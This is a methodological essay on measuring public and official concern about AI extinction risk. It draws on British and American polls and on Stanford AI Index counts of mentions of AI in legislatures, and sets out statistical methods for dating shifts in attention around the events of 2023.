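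In 2026 a majority of Americans were still more concerned than excited, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026). Among adults under 30, the share who were concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 55%.

The question covers every kind of worry about AI, from deepfakes to unemployment, so its level doesn't measure fear of extinction. This American series is useful for measuring change because it started before ChatGPT's release, kept the same wording, and has readings from before and after spring 2023.

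### Why the British series jumps and the American one doesn't

The most important difference is when each series begins. The British polls have two readings from before ChatGPT, in 2016 and 2022. The American question on extinction starts four months after ChatGPT's release, nearly three weeks after GPT-4 and five days after the pause letter became news. If worry rose during those months, the first American reading already includes the rise, and the series can show only later changes. Without its two early readings, the British series would begin at 17% and show no rise either.

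Pew's figures fit this account, since they jump between December 2022 and summer 2023 and then level off. If a series of American polls about extinction from AI had included 2022, it would probably have shown a similar jump, though this is inferred from Pew's broader question.

The question format also affects how much change a poll can show. Asking people to pick three dangers from a list records whether AI is among the first that come to mind, and the share picking AI had plenty of room to rise from 7%. The American question counts anyone who is at least somewhat concerned, including people whose worry comes from films and predates ChatGPT. Its total doesn't change when someone moves from "somewhat" to "very" concerned.

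A difference between the two countries is a weaker explanation for the gap between the British 17% and the American figures. In August 2025, YouGov asked Americans the British question, with a zombie apocalypse added to the list, and 16% picked AI. With a margin of error of 2.8 points, that is indistinguishable from the British result two years earlier. Less than seven weeks before the August poll, 43% of Americans had said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The gap therefore doesn't show that Britons worry less.

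## Counting mentions in legislatures and official documents

Unlike polls, parliamentary transcripts record the subjects that politicians raise themselves, so counting mentions in them is a reasonable way to measure official attention. The best-known count comes from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives 1,247 mentions of AI in the world's legislatures in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, a 1.74-fold rise. Both figures count the phrase "artificial intelligence" in any context, so they measure attention to AI in general and not to extinction risk.

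### How the AI Index counts a mention

The researchers search the minutes or transcripts on national parliaments' websites for "artificial intelligence" in the local language and add up the results for each year. The 2024 edition covers 80 countries, from the United States and Japan to Fiji and San Marino. The researchers tried to include every country, but many parliaments have no public database. Some databases allow searches by title only, so the count would miss a speech that mentions AI during a debate on hospitals. China's National People's Congress meets once a year and publishes no full transcript, so the researchers search only the premier's annual report on the government's work. China therefore adds almost nothing to the total, regardless of how much its officials talk about AI.

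The keyword also misses speakers who say only "AI" or "ChatGPT". If politicians shifted toward these terms during 2023, as seems likely, the count understates that year's rise.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* gives five examples of mentions from 2022. A Zambian minister described a system for forecasting seasonal weather, and a Brazilian deputy talked about remote work. An Australian minister hoped to build on his country's expertise in AI and robotics, a Japanese politician wanted stronger rights over personal data, and a British MP asked whether automated finance might discriminate against some people. None was about extinction, and only the last two were about harm.

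The 2023 rise varied widely between countries. The United Kingdom went from 146 mentions to 405, which is more than a quarter of the worldwide increase, and the United States went from 138 to 240. Spain had the most mentions of any country in 2022, with 273. Its running total rose from 832 at the end of 2022 to 886 a year later, so it must have had only about 54 mentions in 2023. Spain held an early election that July and had no new government until November, so its parliament did little ordinary business for half the year. Without Spain, the worldwide rise would have been about 2.2-fold. The AI Index does not adjust for how often each parliament sat.

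### Two totals for 2023

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives a different total for 2023:

| Edition | Places covered | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 81 | 1,547 | 1,340 | n/a | n/a |
| 2024 | 80 | n/a | 1,247 | 2,175 | n/a |
| 2025 | 75 | n/a | n/a | 1,557 | 1,889 |

The reason, given in a footnote in the 2025 edition, is that several mentions in one legislative session now count as one. Stanford HAI calls this a slight adjustment with minor effects, but the 2023 total fell by 618, or 28%. The list also lost six places (Angola, Bhutan, Cabo Verde, the Gambia, Israel and Samoa), which probably explains little of the fall.

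The new rule affected countries very differently. The 2024 edition lists 1,490 mentions for the United Kingdom from 2016 to 2023, while the 2025 edition lists 710 from 2016 to 2024, less than half as many despite the extra year. Spain's total rose from 886 to 1,200 between the same editions, and the increase of 314 is exactly its count for 2024, so the new rule left its earlier figures unchanged. This is probably because the Spanish parliament's website already returned one result per session, while the British one returned every speech. If so, the older editions counted sessions in Spain but speeches in Britain, and Britain ranked first in 2023 partly because of how its parliament's website returned search results.

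The 2025 edition doesn't define a session, but it must be something like one sitting or one committee meeting, since Spain alone had 314 sessions that mentioned AI in a year. The House of Commons sits on about 150 days a year, and once members mention AI at every sitting, the count can't rise further, even if they go from one mention a day to fifty. Counting by session makes comparisons between countries fairer, but it understates growth where AI is already a common subject.

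Dividing figures from different editions therefore gives wrong answers:

| Calculation | Fold change | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023, both from the 2024 edition | 1.74 | Yes |
| 2023 to 2024, both from the 2025 edition | 1.21 | Yes |
| 2022 from the 2024 edition, 2023 from the 2025 edition | 1.25 | No |
| 2023 from the 2024 edition, 2024 from the 2025 edition | 0.87 | No |

The third calculation gives a 25% rise in 2023 instead of 74%, and the fourth gives a 13% fall in 2024 instead of a 21% rise. Multiplying the two valid results suggests that mentions slightly more than doubled from 2022 to 2024 (1.74 × 1.21 = 2.1). This is approximate because the 74% figure uses the old rule, and a count by session would probably have risen less in 2023. It would be better to take the 2022 value from the data behind the 2025 edition's chart, which Stanford HAI offers for download.

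Starting from 2022 also makes the rise look larger, because mentions fell by 13% that year. From 2021 to 2023, mentions rose about 1.5-fold, allowing for the small revision between the 2023 and 2024 editions.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has no worldwide count of mentions, so the series ends in 2024. Its count of AI laws also changed. The 2025 edition counted 40 laws passed in 2024 across 116 places. The 2026 edition counted 11 passed in 2025, but it covered only the G20 countries and used another organisation's data, so charting the two numbers together would wrongly suggest that lawmaking had collapsed. The change also shows in the cumulative count of US federal laws, which fell from 27 up to 2024 in the 2025 edition to 25 up to 2025 in the 2026 edition.

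### Bills, regulations and committee reports in the United States

The AI Index also tracks American lawmaking with the same keyword:

| United States | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bills proposed | 134 | 88 | 181 | 221 |
| Federal bills passed | 3 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Federal regulations | n/a | 16 | 25 | 59 |

The 2025 edition revises the 181 bills to 171, a much smaller change than the one to mentions. Stanford HAI correctly describes the rise from 88 to 181 as more than a doubling, but 2022 is again a poor baseline because members usually introduce more bills in the first year of a two-year Congress than in the second. Comparing first years, 2021 and 2023, is fairer and gives a rise of about 35%. Comparing whole Congresses gives a 1.8-fold rise, from 222 bills in 2021–22 to 392 in 2023–24 (using the revised figure).

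The number of bills proposed measures attention, and the number of laws passed measures official action. In 2023 the two moved in opposite directions. Congress considered about twice as many AI bills as in 2022 but passed one, down from nine. Worldwide, the number of AI laws passed fell from 39 to 28, while mentions of AI in parliaments rose by 74%. Part of the reason may be that laws take time to pass, since the number passed worldwide rose again in 2024.

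A bill or regulation that contains the phrase even once counts as much as one devoted entirely to AI. For the 2024 edition, two people read each of the 28 laws from 2023 and judged how relevant it was to AI. Only two were mainly about AI, and eight mentioned it in passing. Of the 25 American regulations, four were mainly about AI, including guidance on copyright in works made with AI. A less relevant one required companies to report on their cybersecurity.

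Committee reports, in which congressional committees explain bills or investigations, need care because the AI Index counts them by Congress:

| Congress | Mentions of AI in committee reports |
|---|---|
| 117th (2021–22) | 74 |
| 118th, first year only (2023) | 48 |
| 118th, complete (2023–24) | 136 |

The 118th Congress produced 48 mentions of AI in 2023, about 1.3 times the previous Congress's average of 37 a year. A third of the 48 came from the two Appropriations committees, which decide federal spending. Most of the growth came in 2024, with about 88 mentions. Stanford HAI states that the two-year total of 136 was an increase of 83.8%, which implies 74 mentions in the previous Congress. The chart in the 2024 edition appears to show less interest in the 118th Congress than in the one before because the 118th was only half finished.

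The 2026 edition adds a count of witnesses at congressional hearings related to AI, which rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023 and stood at 102 in 2025. The sevenfold rise in 2023 is the steepest in any of the official series, partly because 18 is a small base. The count also depends on how many witnesses each hearing has, so one hearing with eight witnesses adds as much as four hearings with two. The AI Index sorts the witnesses by subject. General AI governance had the most between 2017 and 2025 (113), followed by national security and defence (74). Anyone who testified about extinction was probably counted under general AI governance, together with people who testified about many other things.

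### Building a count of extinction risk from Hansard

Hansard is the official record of debates in the British Parliament. It's a good place to count mentions of extinction risk, because it is public, nearly verbatim and free to search. The charity mySociety also offers the transcripts as data files, which make it easier to find two terms in the same speech. An analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the period and places in advance, for example both Houses from January 2021 to December 2024, including debates in committee on bills. Hansard leaves out select committees, which question witnesses and publish their own transcripts.
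2. Make the unit one contribution, meaning what one member says before another speaks. Record the debate it belongs to as well, because twenty contributions may all come from a single debate.
3. Find every contribution that contains "artificial intelligence", "AI" in capitals or "superintelligence". This is the broad count.
4. Within the broad count, find contributions that also contain "extinction", "existential", "catastrophic", "wipe out", "end of humanity" or "human race". This is the narrow count.
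5. Read every contribution in the narrow count, which should be small enough for one person. Remove false hits and record each speaker's stance, as with news articles.
6. Check a random sample of the rest of the broad count for mentions that the search terms missed.
7. Divide the narrow count by the broad count and, separately, by all contributions, to get the same two shares as for news articles.
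8. Compare the same months in different years, so that holidays fall in roughly the same places.

In the British Parliament, "AI" can also mean avian influenza, and the country's worst bird flu outbreaks came in the winters of 2021–22 and 2022–23. Counting those speeches would raise the baseline and shrink the measured rise. "Extinction" appears in debates on wildlife and on the protest group Extinction Rebellion, and MPs use "existential threat" about subjects ranging from hospitals to the war in Ukraine. Requiring an AI term in the same contribution removes most of these false matches, but a long speech on farming could still mention both "AI", meaning bird flu, and an "existential threat" to farmers.

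The parliamentary calendar is a bigger problem for weekly data. The House of Commons rose for Easter on 30 March 2023, the day after the pause letter became news. It was in recess again from 25 May to 5 June, so no MP could respond in the chamber during the week of the extinction statement. Parliament was also closed between sessions when the AI Safety Summit met on 1 and 2 November. A weekly series from Hansard would therefore show a delay after all three events, even if every MP had reacted the same day. Any test of whether politicians followed the public has to allow for these breaks.

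### Congress, the United Nations and policy databases

Similar counts are possible for Congress, where the natural denominator is the number of hearings. But printed transcripts can appear many months after a hearing, so counts made early will understate mentions in the latest year.

Counting mentions in Congress also requires someone to read the hits. At the Senate hearing where Sam Altman testified on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. A search for "extinction" or "existential" would miss the remark, which contains neither word. A reader who found it would still have to decide whether the exchange was about extinction or unemployment.

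In the General Debate at the United Nations, which opens each September, nearly every country gives one speech. The public UN General Debate Corpus contains the texts in English. The number of speeches barely changes from year to year, and the share of countries whose leaders mentioned AI risk is easy to understand. Because the debate happens only once a year, the September 2023 speeches can show a change since September 2022, but not whether it came before or after that spring. Figures of speech are also hard to classify. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, asked the assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or Terminators sent to cull the human race. A fair count would probably record this as a mention but not as a warning.

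Policy databases such as Overton gather documents from governments, international bodies and think tanks. They cover far more than legislative debates, but a search that includes think tanks would count campaigners' reports as official attention, so the analyst should restrict it to government sources. Like newspaper archives, these databases add new sources over time.

### The first official documents to name extinction

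Until such counts are available, the dates of particular documents give some idea of when official language changed:

| Date | Official source | Danger named | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | White House report on preparing for the future of AI | Loss of control to superintelligent machines, with extinction as the worst case | Describes the scenario, then sets it aside |
| September 2021 | British national AI strategy | Long-term risk from advanced AI whose goals don't match people's | Promises to take it seriously |
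| 24 May 2023 | Joint statement by the British prime minister and three AI companies | Existential threats | Last in a list of risks discussed |
| 13 September 2023 | Ursula von der Leyen's State of the Union speech | Extinction | Repeats the Center for AI Safety's statement |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Serious, even catastrophic, harm | In the governments' own words |

On 24 May 2023, six days before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk, Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement listed existential threats after disinformation and national security. In the days after 30 May, Sunak acknowledged that people would be concerned by reports of an existential risk comparable to pandemics or nuclear war, and he said the government was looking at it carefully. These remarks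 may not have been prompted entirely by the extinction statement, since the earlier meeting shows that the subject had already reached Downing Street. However, the company heads who brought it there soon signed the extinction statement too.

Von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was quoting when she used the word "extinction". The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries including China and the United States endorsed at the British summit, has the most official weight of the three and the mildest wording. It mentions neither extinction nor existential risk, so a search for those terms would find the speech but miss the declaration.

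Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that until a few years ago policymakers used "AI risks" to mean proven harms. He writes that American government documents, for example from 2016, and European Commission documents, for example from 2021, never list societal collapse among AI's risks. He dates the change to von der Leyen's speech and thinks AI companies promoted distant dangers to draw attention away from present ones.

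Kayser-Bril's example from 2021 holds up fairly well, since the Commission's proposal for the AI Act that April is organised around health, safety and fundamental rights. The American example is weaker, because the White House report of October 2016 raises the possibility of human extinction. The report concludes that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. Kayser-Bril could therefore reply that it doesn't list extinction among the risks that governments should act on, but that is a narrower claim than "never mention". The British strategy of 2021 is also a problem for him, because it takes the long-term danger seriously, though it refers to unforeseeable changes and not to collapse. His date is about four months late if the British statement of May counts.

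The broader claim that such language was rare in official documents before 2023 may well be right, but a handful of documents can't establish it. An analyst could test it using the 75 national AI strategies that Stanford HAI's AI Index lists by year, 67 of which date from before 2023. The analyst would record whether each one names extinction or catastrophe as a danger to prepare for, mentions it only to dismiss it, or leaves it out. The share of pre-2023 strategies in the first group would be the baseline, and later strategies would show how much that share has changed.

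## Comparing the rise with baselines

Between February 2022 and about June 2023, the share of Britons naming AI as a likely cause of human extinction rose from 7% to 17%. That was very fast beside the previous five and a half years, but slow beside the jump in fear of nuclear war after Russia invaded Ukraine. An analyst can reasonably choose among four baselines, depending on the question:

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main weakness |
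|---|---|---|
| The level just before ChatGPT | How much changed in total? | Counts growth that was already under way |
| The earlier trend, extended forward | How much more changed than the old trend would predict? | Needs several earlier readings |
| The rise in attention to AI in general | Did danger become a bigger part of the subject? | Can show a fall while attention to the danger grows |
| Other dangers, measured the same way | Did opinion change about AI or about dangers in general? | News about another danger distorts the comparison |

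The first two baselines sometimes agree. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose only from 37% in 2021 to 38% in December 2022, so the old trend predicts almost no change in 2023. The baselines differ for searches for AI alignment, which Stewart found had roughly quadrupled in the two years to February 2023. At that pace, searches would have grown by another quarter by June without any open letter or statement.

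A trend based on two data points can also mislead. Mentions of AI in the world's legislatures fell by 13% in 2022. If the baseline assumes another 13% fall in 2023, that year's rise is twofold instead of 1.74-fold, but one year's decline is weak evidence of what would have happened next.

For the third baseline, the analyst divides one fold change by another:

relative rise = fold change in attention to AI risk / fold change in attention to AI.

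Dividing the fold change in attention to AI risk by the fold change in attention to AI gives 1 if both grew by the same factor. AI headlines in the ten newspapers of the Málaga study rose 5.16-fold around ChatGPT's release, so extinction headlines in those papers had to rise by more than that to become a larger share of AI headlines. Both fold changes must come from the same source and period. Stewart's figures for alignment and for AI can't be divided this way because one covers two years and the other less than one year.

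### The series on a common footing

Fold changes over different periods aren't comparable until the analyst converts them to a monthly rate. For a fold change *f* over *m* months, the steady monthly growth that would produce it is

growth per month = *f*^(1/*m*) − 1.

For totals covering half a year or a year, *m* runs from the middle of one period to the middle of the next.

| Series | Start | End | Months | Fold change | Points per month | Growth per month |
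|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britons naming AI as a likely cause of extinction | 5% (Sept 2016) | 7% (Feb 2022) | 65 | 1.4 | 0.03 | 0.5% |
| The same | 7% (Feb 2022) | 17% (about June 2023) | 15 | 2.4 | 0.67 | 6.1% |
| Britons wanting a government plan for AI | 27% (Sept 2016) | 44% (Feb 2022) | 65 | 1.6 | 0.26 | 0.8% |
| The same | 44% (Feb 2022) | 64% (about June 2023) | 15 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 2.5% |
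| Americans worried that AI threatens human existence (Monmouth) | 44% (Apr 2015) | 55% (Jan 2023) | 94 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 0.2% |
| Americans concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (Apr 2023) | 43% (Nov 2023) | 7.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.9% |
| Americans more concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 38% (Dec 2022) | 52% (Aug 2023) | 8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 4.0% |
| Worldwide searches for AI alignment | n/a (Feb 2021) | n/a (Feb 2023) | 24 | about 4 | n/a | 5.9% |
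| AI headlines in ten newspapers | 273 | 1,409 | 6 | 5.2 | n/a | 31% |
| Mentions of AI in legislatures | 1,247 (2022) | 2,175 (2023) | 12 | 1.7 | n/a | 4.7% |

Newspaper coverage grew fastest by a wide margin, but that row measures interest in AI generally, not just AI risk. Monthly growth, like fold change, favours series that start low, so it can't rank all the rows fairly.

A monthly rate is also only an average, and the British window includes nine months before ChatGPT was released. If the whole 10-point rise came in the six months after the release, the pace was 1.7 points a month, almost the same as Pew's 1.8.

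### The British poll in full

YouGov's *Brits agree with Donald Trump* (2016) dates the first poll to late September 2016. YouGov also confirms the second poll, from early 2022, in which the figure for nuclear war had already jumped to 61%.

1. From September 2016 to February 2022 is 65 months. AI gained 2 points, or 0.031 a month.
2. Over the next 15 months it gained 10 points, or 0.667 a month.
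3. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 21.7, so the later rise was roughly 20 times faster.
4. The old trend, extended for 15 months, adds 0.5 points and predicts 7.5% for 2023. The actual reading was 9.5 points higher.

The 9.5-point figure is more reliable than the factor of 20, because calculating the factor involves dividing by a very small number. YouGov publishes whole percentages, so the first rise could be anything from 1 to 3 points and the second anything from 9 to 11. Rounding alone could put the factor anywhere from 13 to 48.

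Sampling error widens the range further. The errors in the two rises are linked, since both use the 2022 reading: if it was too low, the first rise looks too small and the second too large. An analyst can allow for this by testing each possible factor *k*. With *a*, *b* and *c* as the readings for 2016, 2022 and 2023, the quantity

(*c* − *b*)/15 − *k*(*b* − *a*)/65

should be close to zero if *k* is the true factor. Values of *k* that put it more than 1.96 standard errors from zero can be ruled out. Assuming 1,747 respondents in each of the first two polls and 1,000 in the third, with the usual correction for weighting, this rules out every factor below about 8. The least favourable rounding lowers that to between 5 and 6. There is no upper limit, because the first rise may not have happened at all. A careful statement would be that worry grew at least five times faster than before, and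 probably about 20 times.

The contrast is smaller for the question about government plans. Support for a plan on AI was already growing by 0.26 points a month, so the later pace was only about five times faster. The earlier trend alone would have added 4 of the 20 points.

### AI beside other dangers

In the 2023 poll AI was still well behind the three leading dangers, though it had closed much of the gap:

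| Named as a likely cause of extinction | Soon after the invasion, 2022 | 2023 | AI's share as a fraction of this one, 2022 | The same, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 61% | 55% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Climate change | 41% | 38% | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| A pandemic | about 30% | 29% | 0.23 | 0.59 |

None of the other risks rose, so a general increase in pessimism can't explain AI's 10-point rise. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already raised the 2022 figure for nuclear war used in this comparison. Measured from January 2022, before the invasion, the figure for nuclear war rose 12 points from its 43%, more than AI's did.

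Nuclear war is also a useful guide to how fast opinion can move. It gained 18 points within weeks, while AI took up to 15 months to gain 10. Climate change shows a more ordinary shift in opinion. According to YouGov, it rose 11 points between 2016 and January 2022, at about a quarter of AI's later monthly pace.

The question on government plans, which doesn't limit respondents to three answers, provides another check because it includes natural hazards that were hardly in the news. Between the January tables of YouGov (2022) and YouGov's 2023 article, the share who wanted a plan rose from 61% to 64% for earthquakes, volcanoes and tsunamis, from 57% to 62% for an asteroid, and from 43% to 64% for AI. Support for plans in general seems to have risen by 3 to 5 points, which leaves 16 to 18 points of AI's 21-point rise as specific to AI.

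### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Famous people had warned of extinction from AI before the spring of 2023. On 1 May 2014, as Nerlich recounts, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. That year Elon Musk tweeted that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how such machines might escape control. In 2015 Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter, though it was about autonomous weapons.

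No published series measures this earlier rise, but two sources limit its possible size. Nerlich found that news coverage turned upward only around 2017, so the warnings didn't produce a lasting surge. In September 2016, 5% of Britons named AI as a likely cause of extinction. If the warnings had a lasting effect on that answer, it was at most 5 points, half the rise of 2022–23. A larger effect could have faded before YouGov first asked.

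The American baseline is more doubtful. In the spring of 2015, eleven months after the *Independent* article, Monmouth University found that 44% of people were worried about AI as a threat to human existence. As far as published polls show, nobody had asked Americans that question before the warnings began. If the warnings had already raised worry, the 11-point increase from 2015 to 2023 understates the growth since, say, 2013.

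Monmouth's only earlier comparison is on a broader question, whether AI will do more harm than good. In 1987, Cambridge Reports found that 39% of Americans expected more harm than good, against 42% in 2015, so general pessimism had barely grown in 28 years, even after the warnings of 2014. But worry about human existence could still have risen in 2014, as it did between 2015 and 2023, when it grew by 11 points while general pessimism stayed flat.

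Monmouth's breakdown by education is weak evidence that publicity had raised the 44%. Worry was far lower among college graduates (28%) than among people with no more than a high-school education (54%), and graduates were more than twice as likely to have heard a lot about recent developments in AI. Based on education alone, people who had heard a lot should have been less worried than average. Monmouth found no substantial difference in worry, so something, perhaps the news itself, offset the effect of education.

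A single monthly Google Trends chart from 2012 to 2023 could show the relative size of the 2014–15 and 2023 peaks in searches, provided the search term is common enough not to show up as zero.

### How high AI ranks

Measuring salience requires a question in which AI competes with every other issue. Gallup, an American polling firm, asks people each month to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) has a category called "Advancement of computers/technology", which would include AI. From January to July 2026, it was below 1% in every month except April, when it reached 1%. In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows the technology category at 1% in August and September.

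These readings come three years after the events of 2023, so they can't show whether AI briefly climbed the ranking that spring, but they do rule out a large climb that lasted. Economic problems drew between 29% and 38% of answers in every month of 2023, so any other issue would have needed a large share of answers to match them.

Polls that offer a list give similar results. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% chose AI as the biggest issue facing the country and 4% chose it first or second, compared with 46% for the cost of living. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which issues would matter most to voters in that year's midterm elections, and 6% put AI and data centers in the top three.

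People can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without treating it as a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken from 29 May to 3 June. It found that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction and left AI off their list, so only about 2% expected extinction and listed AI. That is roughly a third of those who listed AI, hardly more than the 27% of all voters who expected extinction. Most voters who listed AI were apparently thinking of something else, such as jobs. British answers in 2023 fit this. When asked for their first thoughts about AI, 52% mentioned everyday effects, including on work, and 17% mentioned its apocalyptic potential.

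Some evidence points the other way. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI outranked guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue. In Puck's poll, AI also ranked above abortion (2%) but slightly below climate change (6%). Differences this small can reverse with a different sample or question format.

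### Spike or lasting step

A spike is a rise that fades, while a step is a rise that stays. Most real rises are a mixture of the two:

attention after *t* weeks = old level + step + spike × 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the half-life, the time in which the temporary part halves. Suppose a search score is 10 before a news event, 100 at the peak, 40 four weeks later and 25 once it settles. The step is 15 and the spike is 75. After four weeks 15 of the 75 remain, or a fifth, which gives a half-life of 4 × log 2 / log 5, about 1.7 weeks.

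Finding the date of a step requires a different calculation. Segmented regression fits one straight line before a possible break and another after it:

level in month *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × (1 after the break, otherwise 0) + *d* × (months since the break) + error.

Here *c* is the jump and *d* the change in slope. The analyst fits the model for every candidate month and keeps the one with the smallest errors. Trying many dates makes a lucky fit more likely, so the test statistic for a break must exceed a higher threshold than the usual 1.96. The method also needs about a dozen readings on each side of the break, and no poll about extinction has that many. The British series has five known polls, three before ChatGPT's release and two after it. Research!America (2026) has followed American views of AI's risks and benefits since 2020 and reports that the share seeing risks is growing.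 But its chart has no reading between late 2020 and early 2024, so the break could be anywhere in that gap of more than three years.

With so few readings, the best available test is the share of the 2023 rise that remained later, which is the later value minus the old one, divided by the 2023 value minus the old one:

| Measure | Before | 2023 | Later | Share of the rise kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
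| Americans more concerned than excited about AI | 38% | 52% | 50% (June 2025) | 86% |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings related to AI | 18 | 131 | 102 (2025) | 74% |
| Mentions of AI in legislatures | 1,247 | 2,175 | 21% above 2023 (2024) | more than 100% |

General attention to AI and broad concern about it clearly rose in 2023 and stayed higher. The rise in searches for extinction risk looked more like a spike, as they fell back towards their average after the spring.

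Worry about extinction itself is harder to judge. The share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race fell to 36% in late 2024, but most of that fall had reversed by June 2025, according to YouGov (2025), so a fading spike doesn't explain the change. Without a reading from before ChatGPT, we can't tell whether 36% was a return to the old level or still well above it.

The question about likely causes of extinction points more towards a step, since 16% of Americans named AI in YouGov's poll of August 2025, far more than the 7% of Britons who did in 2022. This comparison assumes that about 7% of Americans would also have named AI in 2022. A later British poll would remove the need for that assumption. *Likelihood of various human extinction events* (Field, 2025) lists one that YouGov conducted with 2,225 adults on 20–21 January 2025. *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest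 Threat of Extinction* (Shawcroft) reports that about two thirds named nuclear war, more than just after the invasion, but gives no figure for AI. An AI figure near 17% would confirm a step in Britain, and one near 7% would mean that the 2023 rise had faded.

Broad worry about AI has kept growing. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. That is a point a month, faster than the average pace of the British rise in 2022–23. A series that starts in 2025 will therefore show a rise of similar speed without any of the events of spring 2023.

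## Testing which came first, elite statements or public worry

Elite statements are public warnings by prominent scientists, executives or politicians, such as the pause letter of March 2023 and the extinction statement that May. Worry about AI rose over roughly the same period, and there are three rival accounts of the connection:

| Account | Claim | What polls should show if it is right |
|---|---|---|
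| Warnings first | Elite statements created the worry | Little change until 29 March 2023, then a rise after each warning, mainly among people who heard about it |
| Worry first | People already worried, and the warnings gave them a voice | High worry before the spring, and little change after each warning |
| Products first | ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed both the public and the elite | A rise from December 2022 onward, even among people who never heard the warnings |

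A cause has to come before its effect, so the order of events can refute an account but can't prove one, since an earlier event may have had no effect. Each account may also be true of a different measure. Many Americans may have been ready to call AI a threat long before 2023, while only the events of that year made AI one of the first dangers that came to mind.

### Poll dates against the calendar

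Each row below takes two readings from one pollster and lists the events that fell between them.

| Readings | Events in between | Change | What the pattern rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, April 2015 and 26–30 January 2023 | ChatGPT | Worried about human existence: 44% to 55% | That the warnings of spring 2023 created most of the worry |
| YouGov in Britain, early 2022 and about June 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4, pause letter, Hinton's departure, extinction statement | Named AI as a likely cause of extinction: 7% to 17% | That opinion was already at its 2023 level |
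| Existential Risk Observatory, December 2022 and April 2023 | GPT-4, pause letter | Named AI unprompted: 6.9% to 12.3% | That the whole rise waited for Hinton's departure and the extinction statement |
| Rethink Priorities, mid-April and 2–3 June 2023 | Hinton's departure, extinction statement | Worried a little or not at all in daily life: 72% to 68% | A large, immediate jump in everyday worry after those two events |
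| YouGov in the US, 3 April and 20 November 2023 | Hinton's departure, extinction statement, executive order, British summit | Concerned about the end of the human race: 46% to 43% | A large, lasting rise after those four events |

The Monmouth University poll is the clearest evidence against the warnings-first account because it came two months before the pause letter. But its readings are almost eight years apart, so it can't distinguish the worry-first account from the products-first one. It also doesn't rule out a longer version of the warnings-first account, in which warnings from 2014 onward gradually raised worry.

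Differences in worry between age groups are too inconsistent across polls to count for much as evidence about the products-first account. In the Monmouth poll, worry was highest among people aged 55 and over (61%) and lowest among those under 35 (46%), although the young had heard the most about recent developments in AI. This is some evidence against the account, because if news of ChatGPT had caused the worry, the young would probably have been the most worried. Yet in YouGov's follow-up poll ten weeks later, adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned. Either the young became much more worried in those weeks or, more plausibly, telephone and online polls attract different kinds of young people.

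The British series has the opposite weakness to Monmouth's. It shows a clear rise, but every disputed event falls between its last two readings, so it fits both the warnings-first and products-first accounts. One more reading in February 2023 would have shown how much of the ten-point rise came before the letter.

The Existential Risk Observatory measured the change over a shorter interval, between December 2022 and April 2023. Before showing Americans any news items, it asked them to name three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. The share who named AI rose from 6.9% to 12.3%. The Observatory's post describes this as growth of 178%, but the correct figure is 78%, because 12.3 is 1.78 times 6.9. If each percentage comes from 350 people, 24 named AI in December and 43 in April, and the rise of 5.4 points is only slightly larger than its margin of error of 4.3 points.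 The Observatory suggests that coverage of ChatGPT caused the rise, but GPT-4, the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article in TIME all appeared between the two surveys, and any of them could have contributed.

### April and June 2023

Rethink Priorities asked the same question about everyday worry before and after the warnings of May:

| Worry about AI's negative effects in daily life | Mid-April | 2–3 June |
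|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% |
| Only a little | 45% | 44% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% |
| More than that | 7% | 8% |

The second and fourth rows come from subtraction. Rethink Priorities summarised the change with the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a random June respondent worried more than a random April respondent. Ties count as half:

probability of superiority = (pairs in which June is higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

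A result of 50% would mean no difference. In the table, June is higher in 36.6% of pairs and equal in 31.9%, so counting ties as half gives 36.6 + 15.9 = 52.5%. Rethink Priorities' estimate, from a statistical model that adjusts the sample to match the population, is 52%. Rethink Priorities describes the difference as small, if it exists at all.

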